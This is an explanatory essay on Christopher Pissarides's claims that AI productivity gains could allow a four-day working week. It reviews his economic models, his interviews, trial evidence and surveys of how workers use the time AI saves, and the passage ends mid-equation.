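# Christopher Pissarides on AI, productivity and the four-day working week

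## Pissarides on productivity, leisure and redistribution before ChatGPT

A four-day working week usually means working four days, or about 32 hours, for five days' pay, rather than fitting five days' hours into four. The case for it rests largely on productivity, the output of each hour worked. Someone who works 32 hours instead of 40 must produce 25 per cent more per hour to maintain the same output. In April 2023 the labour economist Christopher Pissarides said that productivity gains from artificial intelligence tools such as ChatGPT could make a four-day week possible. By then he had studied unemployment and wages for decades, and the long-run trend in working hours for nearly twenty years.

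Pissarides, a Cypriot-British economist born in Nicosia in 1948, has taught at the London School of Economics (LSE) since 1976 and is Regius Professor of Economics there. In 2010 he shared the Nobel memorial prize in economics with Peter Diamond and Dale Mortensen for their analysis of markets with search frictions, the obstacles that make it slow and costly for workers and employers to find each other. In 2018 he, Naomi Climer and Anna Thomas founded the Institute for the Future of Work, a London research body that studies how technology changes working lives.

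### How a worker and a firm divide a gain

In a labour market with frictions, a worker and a firm that have found each other would both lose by walking away, since each would have to search again. Their combined loss is the surplus from the match, which Pissarides (2011), the published text of his Nobel lecture, calls a "cake" that the two have to split. Without frictions, competition would fix the wage and they would have nothing to bargain over. Models in this tradition usually assume that the two sides bargain and that the worker gets a fixed share of the surplus.

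Pissarides (2007), in *The Unemployment Volatility Puzzle*, derives the wage that results. In the simplest case, where all jobs are equally productive, it is

w = (1 − β)z + β(p + cθ)

Here w is the wage, p is what the worker produces, and z is the unemployment benefit and the value of time at home that the worker gives up by taking the job. The worker's share of the surplus is β, a number between 0 and 1. Keeping a vacancy open costs the firm c per period, and θ is the number of vacancies per unemployed person, which economists call market tightness. *Markets with Search Frictions* (2010), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' scientific background to the prize, contains the same rule.

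In the derivation, the worker receives the value of being unemployed plus a share β of whatever the job produces above that value. Being unemployed is worth z plus the value of the prospect of finding a job. Firms open vacancies until the expected cost of filling one equals the expected profit, which implies that the prospect is worth cθβ/(1 − β). Substituting this into the worker's pay gives the equation.

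Suppose β is 0.5, a common assumption, and the other values, which are invented, are 60 for z, 100 for p and 10 for cθ. The wage is then 30 + 55 = 85. If output rises by 25 and nothing else changes, the wage becomes 30 + 67.5 = 97.5. The worker and the firm each get 12.5 of the extra output.

This illustration captures only the direct effect. Higher profits also lead firms to open more vacancies, which raises tightness, θ, and workers with better chances elsewhere can hold out for higher pay. When Pissarides fitted a fuller version of the model to American data and let tightness adjust, a 1 per cent rise in productivity raised the average wage by 0.97 per cent. On this view, competition for staff passes most of a productivity gain on to workers, as long as new firms can enter freely and bid for them. But the equation assumes a particular wage bargain, and others are possible. In his Nobel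 lecture, Pissarides accepted the economist Robert Hall's argument that frictions leave a range of wages acceptable to both sides. He added that formal models had yet to explore more fully how institutions influence the outcome.

The basic model also cannot represent a shorter week. People either have a job or do not, their hours are fixed, and output per worker is set outside the model. Leisure enters only through z, as something a person loses on starting work. Pissarides did not use the equation to argue for a four-day week, and anyone who wants to do so has to add a choice about whether to take some of the 12.5 as time instead of money.

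### Why richer people might work less, or more

Economists analyse that choice through two opposing effects. Someone who earns £20 an hour for 40 hours makes £800 a week. If hourly pay rises to £25, they can earn the same £800 in 32 hours and take the rest of the week off. This is the income effect. But an hour off now costs £25 in lost pay instead of £20, which is a reason to work more. This is the substitution effect. Hours fall if the income effect is stronger, but theory alone cannot determine whether it is. Bueren's lecture slides, *Work and Leisure*, cite evidence from Bick and colleagues (2018) that people work fewer hours in countries with higher income per head, which suggests that the income effect tends to be stronger. The relationship is not very strong, though, so the two effects seem to partly cancel out.

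*Trends in Hours and Economic Growth* (Ngai and Pissarides 2006), which Pissarides wrote with his LSE colleague Rachel Ngai and published in 2008, reports that weekly hours of paid work per person of working age fell between 1890 and 1960 from 35.9 to 23.8 in the United States, from 39.7 to 25.1 in France and from 35.4 to 28.5 in Britain. After 1960 the decline slowed in Europe, while hours in the United States began to rise. Ngai and Pissarides explain both the fall and the later rise with a single account that makes little use of the income effect.

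Their model divides time, excluding sleep and schooling, into market work, home production and leisure. Market work is paid, while home production is unpaid work such as cooking, cleaning and child care. An activity counts as home production if someone else could be paid to do it for the household, as with cooking, and as leisure if not, as with watching television.

Two forces then move hours around. People want food, manufactured goods and services in fairly steady proportions, so labour drifts out of farming and manufacturing, where productivity grows fast, and into services, where it grows slowly (the drift behind what economists call cost disease). Because households produce many services for themselves, some of this labour goes into the home. At the same time, bought services are close substitutes for home-made ones and firms become more efficient at providing them than households do,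 which draws work out of the home and into the market. Ngai and Pissarides call this second force marketisation, and for any one type of good they express it as

growth of market hours − growth of home hours = (σ − 1)(γₘ − γₕ)

where σ measures how readily households swap the home-made version for the bought one, and γₘ and γₕ are the growth rates of productivity in the market and the home. Productivity in this equation means the efficiency of labour and capital together. For services they set σ at 2.3 and the gap in growth rates at 0.4 percentage points a year. Market hours in services then gain on home hours by only about half a per cent a year.

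While large numbers of people were leaving the farms, the drift into services had the stronger effect and paid hours fell. Once agriculture had shrunk, marketisation outweighed that drift and paid hours rose, mainly because women moved from housework into jobs. Paid hours therefore follow a shallow U, which roughly matches the American data. Americans aged ten and over averaged 18.5 hours of paid work a week in 1930, 16.5 in the early 1960s and 18.7 in the decade to 2004. Ngai and Pissarides simulated the model and obtained a low of just under 17.9 hours and a recovery to 18.1. The simulation reproduced the turn but only about a third of the fall, and they say that productivity cannot be the whole explanation.

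More important for a four-day week, leisure does not grow in the long run in the main version of the model. Ngai and Pissarides assumed conventional preferences, under which the income and substitution effects of steady growth cancel out. When paid hours fall in this version, people do more unpaid work at home rather than take time off.

In an extension of the model, Ngai and Pissarides allowed leisure to rise. Much leisure depends on equipment, such as a television or a computer, and has no close substitute on the market, so the time people give to it grows along with the time they give to services. American time-use surveys for 2003 and 2004 showed about 50 hours of work and 39 of leisure a week, and from these they calculated that work would eventually fall to 44 hours and leisure would rise to 45. They expected this to take a very long time. The work figures combine paid and unpaid work,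 averaged over everyone above the age of 15. Paid hours per head rise slightly in the same calculation, because the move of housework into the market outweighs the growth of leisure. Pissarides's most detailed study of working time therefore does not support a forecast of a four-day week. It is also an incomplete guide to policy, since the model leaves out taxes and legal limits on weekly hours, both of which he and Ngai thought likely to matter for the differences between Europe and America.

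### The Brussels lecture of 2019

Pissarides gave more attention to leisure in *The Future of Work in Europe*, which he presented to a wider audience at the Brussels Economic Forum on 18 June 2019. He said that people split the gains from higher productivity and income between spending more and taking more time off. The time off had come as shorter weekly hours, free weekends, more part-time work and, above all, longer paid holidays. He pointed to what he called a very good correlation between productivity and annual hours across the rich countries of the OECD. Within the European Union, Germans worked the shortest hours and Greeks the longest, and the two countries were at opposite ends of the productivity ranking.

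The comparison fits the income effect, but two countries at the extremes are weak evidence for how the link works, and the broader evidence in Bueren's slides is more mixed. Annual hours are also a poor measure of the length of a full-time week. They fall when more people work part-time or holidays get longer, even if everyone in a full-time job still works five days a week. A country can therefore become richer and work fewer hours, as Germany has, without getting closer to a four-day week.

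Pissarides brought up time off mainly to explain where new jobs would come from. He cited estimates that automation would displace about 15 per cent of jobs over 15 to 20 years, and he expected two sectors above all to take people on: health and care, and hospitality and entertainment. People with more free time and more money go to restaurants, hotels and concerts, and somebody has to staff them. (He thought that Keynes, who in 1930 imagined a fifteen-hour week, had left such services out of account.)

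Pissarides was less optimistic about what happens inside firms. An employer who brings in machines at short notice and keeps staff on long hours so that the machines never stand idle raises productivity, but also raises stress and eventually absence and poor health. The same employer could give the dull parts of each job to the machine and retrain people for the rest, though this might lower productivity in the short run. A new technology can therefore lengthen or shorten the working day, depending on how managers use it. Pissarides called higher incomes from automation "the easy part". He thought it was harder to provide good work for everybody who wants it, meaning work that is good for health and motivation as well as for pay.

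### Taxes, transfers and subsidised jobs

In these years Pissarides hardly changed his view that markets left alone would not spread the gains to everyone, but his recommendations to governments varied.

In Davos in 2015, Pissarides doubted that taxing high incomes to pay for transfers could work. He preferred to subsidise services that create jobs. In the Brussels lecture, he argued that when a government helps a family pay for child care, it creates two jobs, one for the carer and one for the parent, usually the mother, who would otherwise have stayed at home. The subsidy therefore speeds up marketisation. He credited taxes and subsidies of this kind with part of the high employment in the Nordic countries, where 15 to 20 per cent of workers are in health and care, against around 5 per cent in Greece.

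A year later he sounded more favourable to cash. On 20 January 2016, in a Davos session on a world without work, he called for new policies to redistribute from people who do well in the market to those left behind. He said he very much favoured one such policy, a universal minimum income, if governments could provide it "without taking away incentive to work at the lower end of the market". BIEN, a network that promotes discussion of basic income, transcribed his remarks and reported them as support for a universal basic income, which the state pays regularly to everyone whether or not they work. He may have meant something narrower, since a minimum income can also be a top-up that shrinks as earnings rise.

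By 2019 Pissarides put employment first. He told the Brussels audience that there was no surer way to inclusive growth, and that transfers had an important role for people moving between sectors but had to be temporary for each worker. In a footnote to the lecture, he still called basic income simple to run and an effective safety net, and asked for more pilot studies. He judged Finland's limited experiment of 2017 and 2018 a success because recipients felt happier and faced no disincentives beyond those already built into existing benefits. But he worried that an unconditional payment to everyone might be too expensive, and he thought some conditions necessary for cases such as disability, large families and job search.

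Subsidised child care, a minimum income that preserves the incentive to work, and temporary help for displaced workers all reflect a concern with encouraging work that goes back to Pissarides's research on unemployment. In his Nobel lecture he contrasted "passive" support, which pays people without preconditions, with "active" policies that help them back into work. He blamed passive support for poor results in the 1980s and praised Sweden for leading on active policies.

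They fit together less well on money and duration. A universal payment needs far more tax revenue than help for people between jobs, and some of it would have to come from higher earners. In 2015 he had doubted that governments could tax them for this purpose. In the 2019 footnote he explains that marginal tax rates would have to rise so that people on higher incomes subsidise those on lower ones, but not why this should now work. He had also wanted transfers to be temporary for each worker, which a basic income cannot be. The two are compatible if the time limit applies only to support for people changing jobs and everyone also receives a permanent basic income, but he did not say so explicitly. His aim seems to have stayed the same while his confidence in cash payments rose and fell.

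In Brussels, Pissarides asked governments for lighter regulation, easier entry for new firms, training, income support, education and research. His remedies did not include shorter working hours; he expected people to take time off by choice as they grew richer.

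## What he said about the four-day week in 2023, and on what conditions

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Pissarides had argued in Brussels that people take part of a productivity gain as time off, and he applied this view to ChatGPT in an interview with Bloomberg's Tom Rees at a conference in Glasgow. "We could move to a four-day week easily," he said in the story, published on 5 April 2023. Newspapers and magazines in several countries ran the story.

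### The Glasgow interview

In the version reprinted as Fortune's *ChatGPT could finally turn workers' 4-day week dream into reality*, Pissarides said chatbots could take over "lots of boring things that we do at work" and leave the interesting parts of office work to people. Workers would then produce more in each hour and could take some of the gain as leisure, possibly as a four-day week. He gave neither a date nor a figure for the gain in productivity. The step from higher productivity to more leisure has the least support in his own research, since steady growth leaves leisure unchanged in the main version of his model with Ngai.

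He said the technology could make a "big difference" to productivity if employers used it well, but that they could also use it to watch their staff or invade their privacy. Workers would need training in the skills that the new tools call for. He also expected companies to adopt the technology slowly, even though it was "moving fast", and thought the delay would make the change less painful. If AI takes a long time to have a real impact, as he said it would, any shorter week that depends on it will take a long time too.

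The interview was partly a response to fears about jobs. Ten days earlier, in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues (2023) had estimated for the bank Goldman Sachs that AI could eventually raise annual global GDP by 7 per cent. Press reports focused on another estimate, that generative AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs worldwide to automation. This figure adds up the work AI could do, much of it in jobs only partly affected, so it is not a forecast of 300 million people out of work. The bank's economists also noted that new occupations had historically made up for the jobs lost to automation, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *The potentially large effects of artificial intelligence* (2023).

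Pissarides agreed. He said there was "just no limit to how much work humanity could generate" if people really wanted to work. This is a good reason not to expect mass unemployment, but it also means people and firms can always use the hours AI frees for more work, so a four-day week would come only if they chose not to.

### From April to December

Later in April he made the case on American television, in an interview with Stuart Varney, and was more explicit about pay than he had been in Glasgow. In Fox Business' *AI could be tipping point to get US to four-day workweek*, he said that machines would do many tasks faster and better than people, so workers could make the same product and earn the same money in much less time. They could then take the extra time off "if you want". (The article quotes him as saying that "pace is driven by productivity", but the rest of the passage suggests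 that he said "pay".) He asked whether children would go to school for only four days if their parents worked four, but still called the idea "feasible".

In December 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, Pissarides told Fortune that he now considered his thoughts about a shorter week "more justified" (Prakash, 2023, *Nobel Prize-winning economist who said ChatGPT would result in a four-day workweek*). He said pay would not fall, because productivity would improve. People would be able to do five days' work in four "in many professions", which leaves open that in others they could not. The gain might take a few years to appear in the productivity figures, and society would need more investment in technology and supportive policies before it benefited in earnest.

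He was less certain about the technology itself, saying that AI was harder to predict than earlier kinds of automation because nobody knew how inventors would develop it. How people used it, he said, was "still a matter of choice". As an example of how much the use matters, Prakash's article cites a Boston Consulting Group study in which AI raised performance by 40 per cent for some groups working on a creative project, while performance on business problem-solving fell by 23 per cent.

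By the end of 2023, he had said that the four-day week depended on training, investment, policy and good use of the technology, and that it applied only to some occupations. He did not explain in any of these interviews why employers would let workers have the whole gain, though he had spoken about inequality in September.

Others tended to drop his qualifications when they retold the story. Bloomberg opened its report by saying that ChatGPT "opens the door" to a four-day week, and The Star used nearly the same words in its headline, *ChatGPT opens door to four-day week, says Nobel Prize winner* (2023). Fortune used "could" in its April headline, but by December it was describing him as the economist who had said that ChatGPT "would result in" a four-day week, although Prakash's own text says only that a four-day week "could become a widespread norm". IBTimes UK used "could" in the headline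 *Nobel Prize-Winning Economist Says Generative AI Could Create A 4-Day Workweek* and "would" in the article. Joe O'Connor and Jared Lindzon used stronger wording still in BetaKit's *How AI stands to dramatically change the future of work*, an extract from their 2026 book, where they write of his belief that AI "will usher in" a four-day week in the coming years. Pissarides did say on television that productivity "will increase" and that people "will be able" to work less for the same income, but he had described actually working less as a matter of choice.

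### What five days' pay for four days' work requires

In the usual formula, which *Assessing health, wellbeing, and working life impacts of a 4-day week* calls "100–80–100", staff do 100 per cent of their previous work in 80 per cent of the hours for 100 per cent of the salary. Output per hour therefore rises by 25 per cent (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25), and so does hourly pay.

The invented figures below continue the example of the worker on £20 an hour, who now makes 100 units a week. In the last column, the employer raises hourly pay only half as fast as output per hour grows.

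| | Five days | Four days, all of the gain as time | Four days, pay rising half as fast as output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours a week | 40 | 32 | 32 |
| Output per hour | 2.5 | 3.125 (+25%) | 3.75 (+50%) |
| Weekly output | 100 | 100 | 120 |
| Weekly pay | £800 | £800 | £800 |
| Hourly pay | £20 | £25 | £25 |
| Labour cost per unit | £8 | £8 | £6.67 |

In the middle column the worker takes the whole gain as time. The employer still pays £8 for each unit, so is no better or worse off. An employer who has paid for the software and the training may well want something in return, and then a 25 per cent gain is not enough. The gain needed depends on how the two sides divide it. When Pissarides fitted his bargaining model to American data, wages rose by 0.97 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in productivity. If this held for so large a change, a gain of about 26 per cent would be enough,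 which fits his confidence that pay need not fall. The model does not cover whether employers would agree to give the gain as time.

AI could greatly speed up one task and still save a worker much less than a day a week. To fit a 40-hour week into four days, a worker has to save eight hours. Fox Business reported that Goldman Sachs had found about two-thirds of American jobs were exposed to AI to some degree, and that AI could do between a quarter and a half of the tasks in those jobs. If those tasks take up half of someone's time, AI must cut the time they need by 40 per cent, from 20 hours to 12. If they take up a quarter, it must cut that time by 80 per cent, from ten hours to two.

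Goldman's later work gives an idea of how close AI has come to making a four-day week possible. In *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that in March 2026 the bank's economists found no such relationship across the whole economy, but a boost of about 30 per cent in two particular uses. A worker who spent an entire 40-hour week on such a use could finish in just under 31 hours. One who spent half the week on it would save between four and five hours.

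Some jobs do not fit the calculation, because much of what the employer pays for is having someone there. A receptionist with a chatbot may answer letters faster, but a desk that is open for 40 hours still needs someone behind it for 40 hours. If each receptionist works 32 hours, the employer needs 25 per cent more of them. Pissarides's question about schools raises the same problem.

### Trials of the four-day week

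Employers began testing whether staff could do five days' work in four before chatbots were widely used. The best-known British trial ran from June to December 2022, with 61 organisations and around 2,900 workers, and ended within weeks of ChatGPT's release. *The Results Are In* (Lewis, Stronge and colleagues, 2023) reported the findings the following February. Autonomy, a think tank that advises employers on shorter hours, organised the trial with two bodies that promote the four-day week. Researchers from Boston College and Cambridge carried out the surveys and interviews.

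Organisations had two months of workshops and coaching to prepare. They had to keep pay at 100 per cent and give staff a "meaningful" reduction in hours, but could choose how. Some closed on Fridays, others staggered days off, and a restaurant averaged 32 hours a week over the year. The researchers compared each organisation and its staff before and after, without a control group.

At the end, 56 of the 61 were continuing the policy and 18 had made it permanent. A year later at least 54 were still operating it, 31 of them permanently, according to Autonomy's *Making It Stick* (2024). Of the employees surveyed, 71 per cent had less burnout and 39 per cent were less stressed.

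The evidence on productivity is much weaker. Average hours fell only from 38 a week to 34, and average days worked from 4.86 to 4.52, because some organisations cut less than a full day and some people still worked on their day off. Maintaining output on those hours requires people to produce about 12 per cent more per hour, half the gain needed for a full four-day week. The researchers did not use a common measure of output because the organisations kept such different records. Instead, they asked employers how the trial had affected productivity, and the average answer was 7.5 on a scale from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive).

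Revenue rose by 1.4 per cent over the trial in the 23 organisations with enough data. In a separate group of 24, it was 35 per cent higher than in an earlier comparison period. Neither figure isolates the effect of shorter hours. For most organisations the earlier period was the second half of 2021, when the pandemic was still disrupting business, and revenue also rises when prices do. A more modest conclusion is that these employers did not see a loss large enough to make them stop. Employees may have adjusted partly by working faster, since 62 per cent said that their pace of work had increased.

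In July 2025, the sociologist Wen Fan and three colleagues published a larger study, of 141 organisations and 2,896 employees, in *Nature Human Behaviour*. All four had worked on the British surveys, so the study is not an independent check. The trials took place in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, Britain and the United States. Employers spent about eight weeks removing unnecessary meetings and other low-value work, then ran the shorter week for six months.

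Fan's team also surveyed staff at 12 companies that had shown interest but did not go ahead. Dolan (2025) reports in *Large-scale trial finds four-day workweek improves employee well-being and physical health* that hours fell by about five a week in the trial organisations and stayed stable in the comparison group. Burnout, job satisfaction, mental health and physical health improved only in the trial organisations. People whose hours fell most tended to gain most, and the improvements were still there after twelve months. The researchers traced much of the benefit to people sleeping better, being less tired and feeling more able to do their job well.

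The comparison group makes the evidence on well-being much stronger than the British report's. Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier* points out that the study did not analyse company-wide productivity, so the comparison group does not strengthen the evidence on output. Fan argued that the companies were evidently not worried about profits, since more than 90 per cent of them kept the shorter week.

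But these companies had volunteered, probably because they already expected the policy to work for them. In Britain nine of the 70 that signed up never started, most often because they felt unprepared. Two-thirds of those that supplied data had 25 employees or fewer. In the international study most were professional firms or non-profits. A hospital or a factory might do much worse. Employees also reported their own well-being and knew that good results could help them keep the day off. Fan would prefer a trial that assigned companies to the shorter week at random, though she doubts that many would agree.

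Neither trial tested AI. Employers freed the time by reorganising work, which supports Pissarides in one respect, since some offices can evidently do without part of the working week. The trials don't show whether chatbots would free more hours or only speed up tasks that a well-prepared employer has already cut.

### Autonomy's estimate for 2033

In a paper for Autonomy, Garcia, Kikuchi and Stronge (2023) then estimated that AI could let 8.8 million workers in Great Britain, 28 per cent of the workforce, work 32 hours a week for the same pay by 2033. They also estimated that 27.9 million, or 88 per cent, could work at least 10 per cent fewer hours. According to Firstpost's *Will AI lead to a four-day workweek, reduce office hours?* (2023), the workers most likely to qualify include lawyers, accountants, clerks, customer service staff and schoolteachers, whose hours are tied to their pupils'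 hours.

Hurst (2023) explains in *Millions could be working a four-day week by 2033 thanks to AI* that the estimate combines data on the tasks in each occupation, from the American government's O*NET database, with a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would add 1.5 per cent a year to productivity. That compounds to about 16 per cent over ten years, which is too little for the average worker to reach a four-day week. The 8.8 million are people whose jobs are more exposed to AI than most.

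Garcia and his co-authors also wrongly treat a 20 per cent gain in productivity as enough for a 20 per cent cut in hours. It allows a cut of only 16.7 per cent, from 40 hours to about 33 hours and 20 minutes. A 20 per cent cut needs a 25 per cent gain, so the total should exclude anyone whose gain lies between 20 and 25 per cent, and 8.8 million is probably too high even if the forecast is right. The workforce figures in the American version are also inconsistent. Garcia and his co-authors put 35 million workers at 28 per cent of the workforce, which implies a workforce of 125 million, and 128 million at 71 per cent, which implies one of 180 million.

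The forecast matters more than the slip. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* also gives a figure of 1.5 per cent, but as the total gain by 2035, about a tenth of what Autonomy assumed over a decade. On that estimate, AI would save the average worker little more than half an hour a week. By July 2026, Pissarides had come to doubt that AI would restore fast productivity growth, according to TechCentral.ie's *Nobel Prize-winning economist says AI unlikely to restore high productivity growth* (2026).

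Autonomy presented its numbers as a possibility rather than a prediction. Its paper "identifies an opportunity and not a destiny", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI productivity gains could result in four-day weeks for millions*. Autonomy said the outcome would depend on wages, government policy, the strength of trade unions and other factors. It recommended "automation hubs", in which unions and employers would agree on how to introduce the tools and shorten hours together. Pissarides had spoken of supportive policies but had not named any of this kind.

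Carl-Benedikt Frey, an Oxford economist who studies automation, accepted that any technology that raises productivity could in principle let people work less. But he told Prakash (2023), in *AI should make the 4-day work week possible for millions of workers*, that it might not do so in practice. Americans could have taken all of the twentieth century's productivity gains as leisure, he said, but "people decided to continue to work", perhaps because they preferred higher incomes.

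Early evidence on AI is consistent with Frey's doubt. Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) used American time diaries from 2004 to 2023 and found that people in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer hours and had less leisure. One reason they give is the substitution effect, because AI makes an hour of work more productive. Another is that AI helps employers monitor their staff, a use Pissarides had warned about in Glasgow. The working day lengthened most where competition in the labour and product markets was strong. The diaries end in ChatGPT's first full year, and an association cannot show what later tools will do.

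## Who receives the gain: pay, time off and regulation, 2023 to 2026

An employer whose staff produce 25 per cent more per hour can afford to give them a day off each week on full pay, or can keep them working five days and use the extra output to raise wages, cut prices or pay shareholders more. In April 2023 Pissarides explained how employers could come to afford the day off, but not why they would choose to give it. When interviewers asked him who would benefit from AI, his answers were less hopeful than his earlier comments on the four-day week.

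### AI and inequality

In an LSE podcast released on 7 September 2023, Pissarides told Maayan Arad that the more he studied AI, the more optimistic he became about jobs, but that AI "will not help us have a more equal society". In his view, inequality had worsened most in the 1980s, when computers helped professionals and took over the filing and administration that had led younger workers to better jobs. With AI, the fear was that lower-paid people would lose their wages or see them fall behind higher incomes. He considered the United States the worst example, saying that almost all recent productivity gains there had gone to the very top.

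He said avoiding this would take careful planning and state help, and that governments would find it hard because they did not want to upset wealthy voters. He called it "complete nonsense" for a government to claim it could not afford to protect low-paid health and education workers from inflation.

A four-day week that depends on AI would be hard to extend to nurses. Pissarides told Arad that AI would not help underpaid nurses, because patients need human care. A hospital therefore cannot use hours saved by a chatbot to give nurses a day off. Nurses will share in the gain only if the state collects some of it elsewhere and spends it on their pay or on more staff. Pissarides did not draw these conclusions himself, and he did not mention working hours in the interview.

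Pissarides connected inequality with time off in an interview with Joe O'Connor and Jared Lindzon for *Do More in Four*, their 2026 book on the shorter week. In the passage that BetaKit printed, he said that AI without any regulation would produce "even bigger inequalities than previous technologies". He wanted regulation so that everyone would benefit, but he did not name a specific rule. He added that if employers were not going to pay people more for being so much more productive, "you might as well give them some more time off".

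Giving staff time off is often no cheaper for a firm than giving them more money. Cutting the week from five days to four on full pay raises the cost of each hour worked by a quarter, just as a 25 per cent pay rise would. A firm that can sell everything its staff produce has no reason to prefer the shorter week to the pay rise. A firm with a fixed amount of work has less use for the extra hours and might give them up to keep its staff happy, but it could also manage with fewer staff.

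O'Connor and Lindzon introduce Pissarides's remarks with figures from the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank. They write that between 1973 and 2013 productivity rose by 74 per cent and average hourly compensation by only 9 per cent after inflation. His question "Why would it be different for AI?" comes soon afterwards, but he did not supply the figures.

Economists dispute how wide the gap is. The institute's 9 per cent figure covers production and non-supervisory workers, and the average for all employees rose faster because it includes high earners. The gap also looks wider when economists adjust pay for consumer prices and output for the prices of what American firms produce, because consumer prices have risen faster. The faster growth in high earners' pay supports Pissarides's complaint that the gains had gone to the top.

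O'Connor and Lindzon also write that people work the same hours now as when the light bulb was invented. This is wrong for the United States, where annual working hours have fallen by roughly 40 per cent since 1870, from nearly 3,000 to about 1,800, according to a calculation the economist Alex Tabarrok described to Lichtenberg (2026) in *You’re looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*.

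In April 2026 Pissarides sounded more hopeful. According to Politis' *AI is changing work but not as we fear*, he argued in his annual lecture at the University of Cyprus that AI could reduce inequality, because many of the tools are cheap and easy to use. A professional in a poorer country could now get help that only large organisations used to have. He said the benefits would still be uneven without investment in education and infrastructure. The newspaper paraphrased this part of the lecture, so it is hard to tell how confident he was.

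Pissarides had changed his emphasis more than his position. In the earlier interview with Arad he focused on who ends up with the money, and in Cyprus on who can use AI. A self-employed designer who pays for a chatbot keeps what she earns with it, but an employee who produces more with one may not share in the gain, because the employer decides what to do with it. In both years Pissarides expected a good outcome only if governments acted, though he spoke of public pay in 2023 and of education and infrastructure in 2026.

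Workers have not shared evenly in the benefits of cheap AI tools so far. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 American adults in summer 2026 and found that 55 per cent of workers did not use AI regularly. A third said it saved them at least an hour a week. Only 9 per cent said it saved them eight hours or more, and they accounted for over half of the hours saved. The savings rose steeply with education, income and seniority. These are people's own estimates, but the pattern looks more like the one Pissarides feared in 2023 than the one he hoped for in Cyprus.

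### The Pissarides Review and "good work"

Pissarides's largest research project of these years was about job quality. The Institute for the Future of Work ran it for three years with Imperial College London and Warwick Business School, and the Nuffield Foundation funded it. The Institute published the final report, *The Pissarides Review into the Future of Work and Wellbeing*, in January 2025. In his introduction, Pissarides traces the project to his work on frictions, which here include a lack of skills and the need to relocate.

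The researchers mapped technological change across England and used job adverts to track which skills employers wanted. They surveyed firms about the technology they had adopted and followed some in case studies. They also surveyed workers about the technology they used, the quality of their jobs and their quality of life.

Almost 80 per cent of firms in the survey had adopted AI, robots or other automated equipment for physical tasks in the three years to 2023, and about as many had done so for cognitive tasks. These figures cover a broad range of technologies and a period mostly before ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence about chatbots. But the findings on job quality are relevant to Pissarides's hope that chatbots would take over the boring parts of work. Automation often made work more routine and intense and left people less discretion. Workers who used new technologies, particularly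 AI, tended to feel more anxious and insecure. The researchers concluded that benefits such as better skills and less routine work "cannot be assumed and must be consciously shaped". Results were better where firms involved their staff and introduced the technology with a clear purpose, and where more had been invested in skills and connectivity.

The Review calls on governments to treat good work as a goal across all policy, to invest much more in skills and connectivity, and to give workers stronger protections and a say in decisions about technology. None of its ten key findings proposes shorter hours. Staff with a say in how their employer introduces AI could ask for time off in return, but the Review presents participation as a way to improve well-being and productivity.

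Pissarides (2025) sets out similar priorities in *Labour markets and the future of work*, a chapter in the LSE volume *The London Consensus*. He argues that new technologies will require many people to change jobs but do not threaten to end work. Some of the new tasks will need advanced scientific skills, and nearly every job will need basic knowledge of the technology. He says companies and governments share responsibility for helping people make the change at a time of growing demand for good work. The chapter's abstract does not mention working hours either.

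### What people do with the time they save

Nine per cent of American workers report that AI saves them eight hours or more a week, which is at least a full working day. If they could keep that time, they would already have a four-day week. Several studies have looked at what happens to the time saved.

The most detailed evidence comes from Denmark. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. They chose 11 occupations in which chatbots were likely to matter early, including accountants, software developers, teachers and office clerks. They matched the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT appeared.

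They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and their estimates are precise enough to rule out an average change of more than 2 per cent, or about 50 minutes in a 40-hour week. The result was the same for daily chatbot users and for those who reported large productivity gains. Among users, 85 per cent said they spent the time they saved on other tasks at work. Some of these tasks were new, such as checking what the chatbot had written.

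One reason for the lack of effect is that workers saved little time. In an earlier version of the paper, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put the average saving at 3 per cent, a little over an hour a week. But hours and earnings did not change even in workplaces that encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained staff to use them, where 19 per cent of workers reported saving more than an hour a day. The records end in December 2024, and the tools have improved a great deal since then.

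Official records can also miss time off that people take without leaving work. Suh and Oh (2026) of the Bank of Korea surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025 for *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, asking how long they actually worked, excluding breaks and idle time. Generative AI had cut working time by an average of 3.8 per cent, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week, among those who had used it in the past week. About half of these users had saved almost no time, while a small group had saved more than 20 per cent, enough for a four-day week.

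Suh and Oh also asked people to rate their current output against a pre-AI level of 100. People who saved more time did not report larger increases in output (the correlation was 0.008), and Suh and Oh conclude that workers took most of the gain as leisure on the job. This fits Pissarides's view that people want some of a productivity gain as time, but they got that time in small pieces, and the working week stayed the same length. The leisure may not last, because Suh and Oh expect that employers who want more output will have to reorganise work and change incentives. Employers could use the same reorganisation to shorten the week, as the companies in the four-day trials did, but nothing in the Korean results suggests that many will.

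Scientists come closest to saving a whole day. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 researchers in Britain and the United States, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They spent most of that time on more research. Nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. AI had made some stages of research easier, which left more to test and check. Codreanu told Gamble that the tasks AI is not yet good at still hold discovery back.

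Many scientists choose their own projects and enjoy them, so they may be unusually keen to fill the time with work. Their answers still support Pissarides's remark that there is no limit to the work people can find to do, and show how this can keep hours long even without pressure from an employer.

Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, whose American time diaries showed longer hours in occupations more exposed to AI, offer a reason why the division of the gain affects hours. In their model an employer offers

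pay = a + bX

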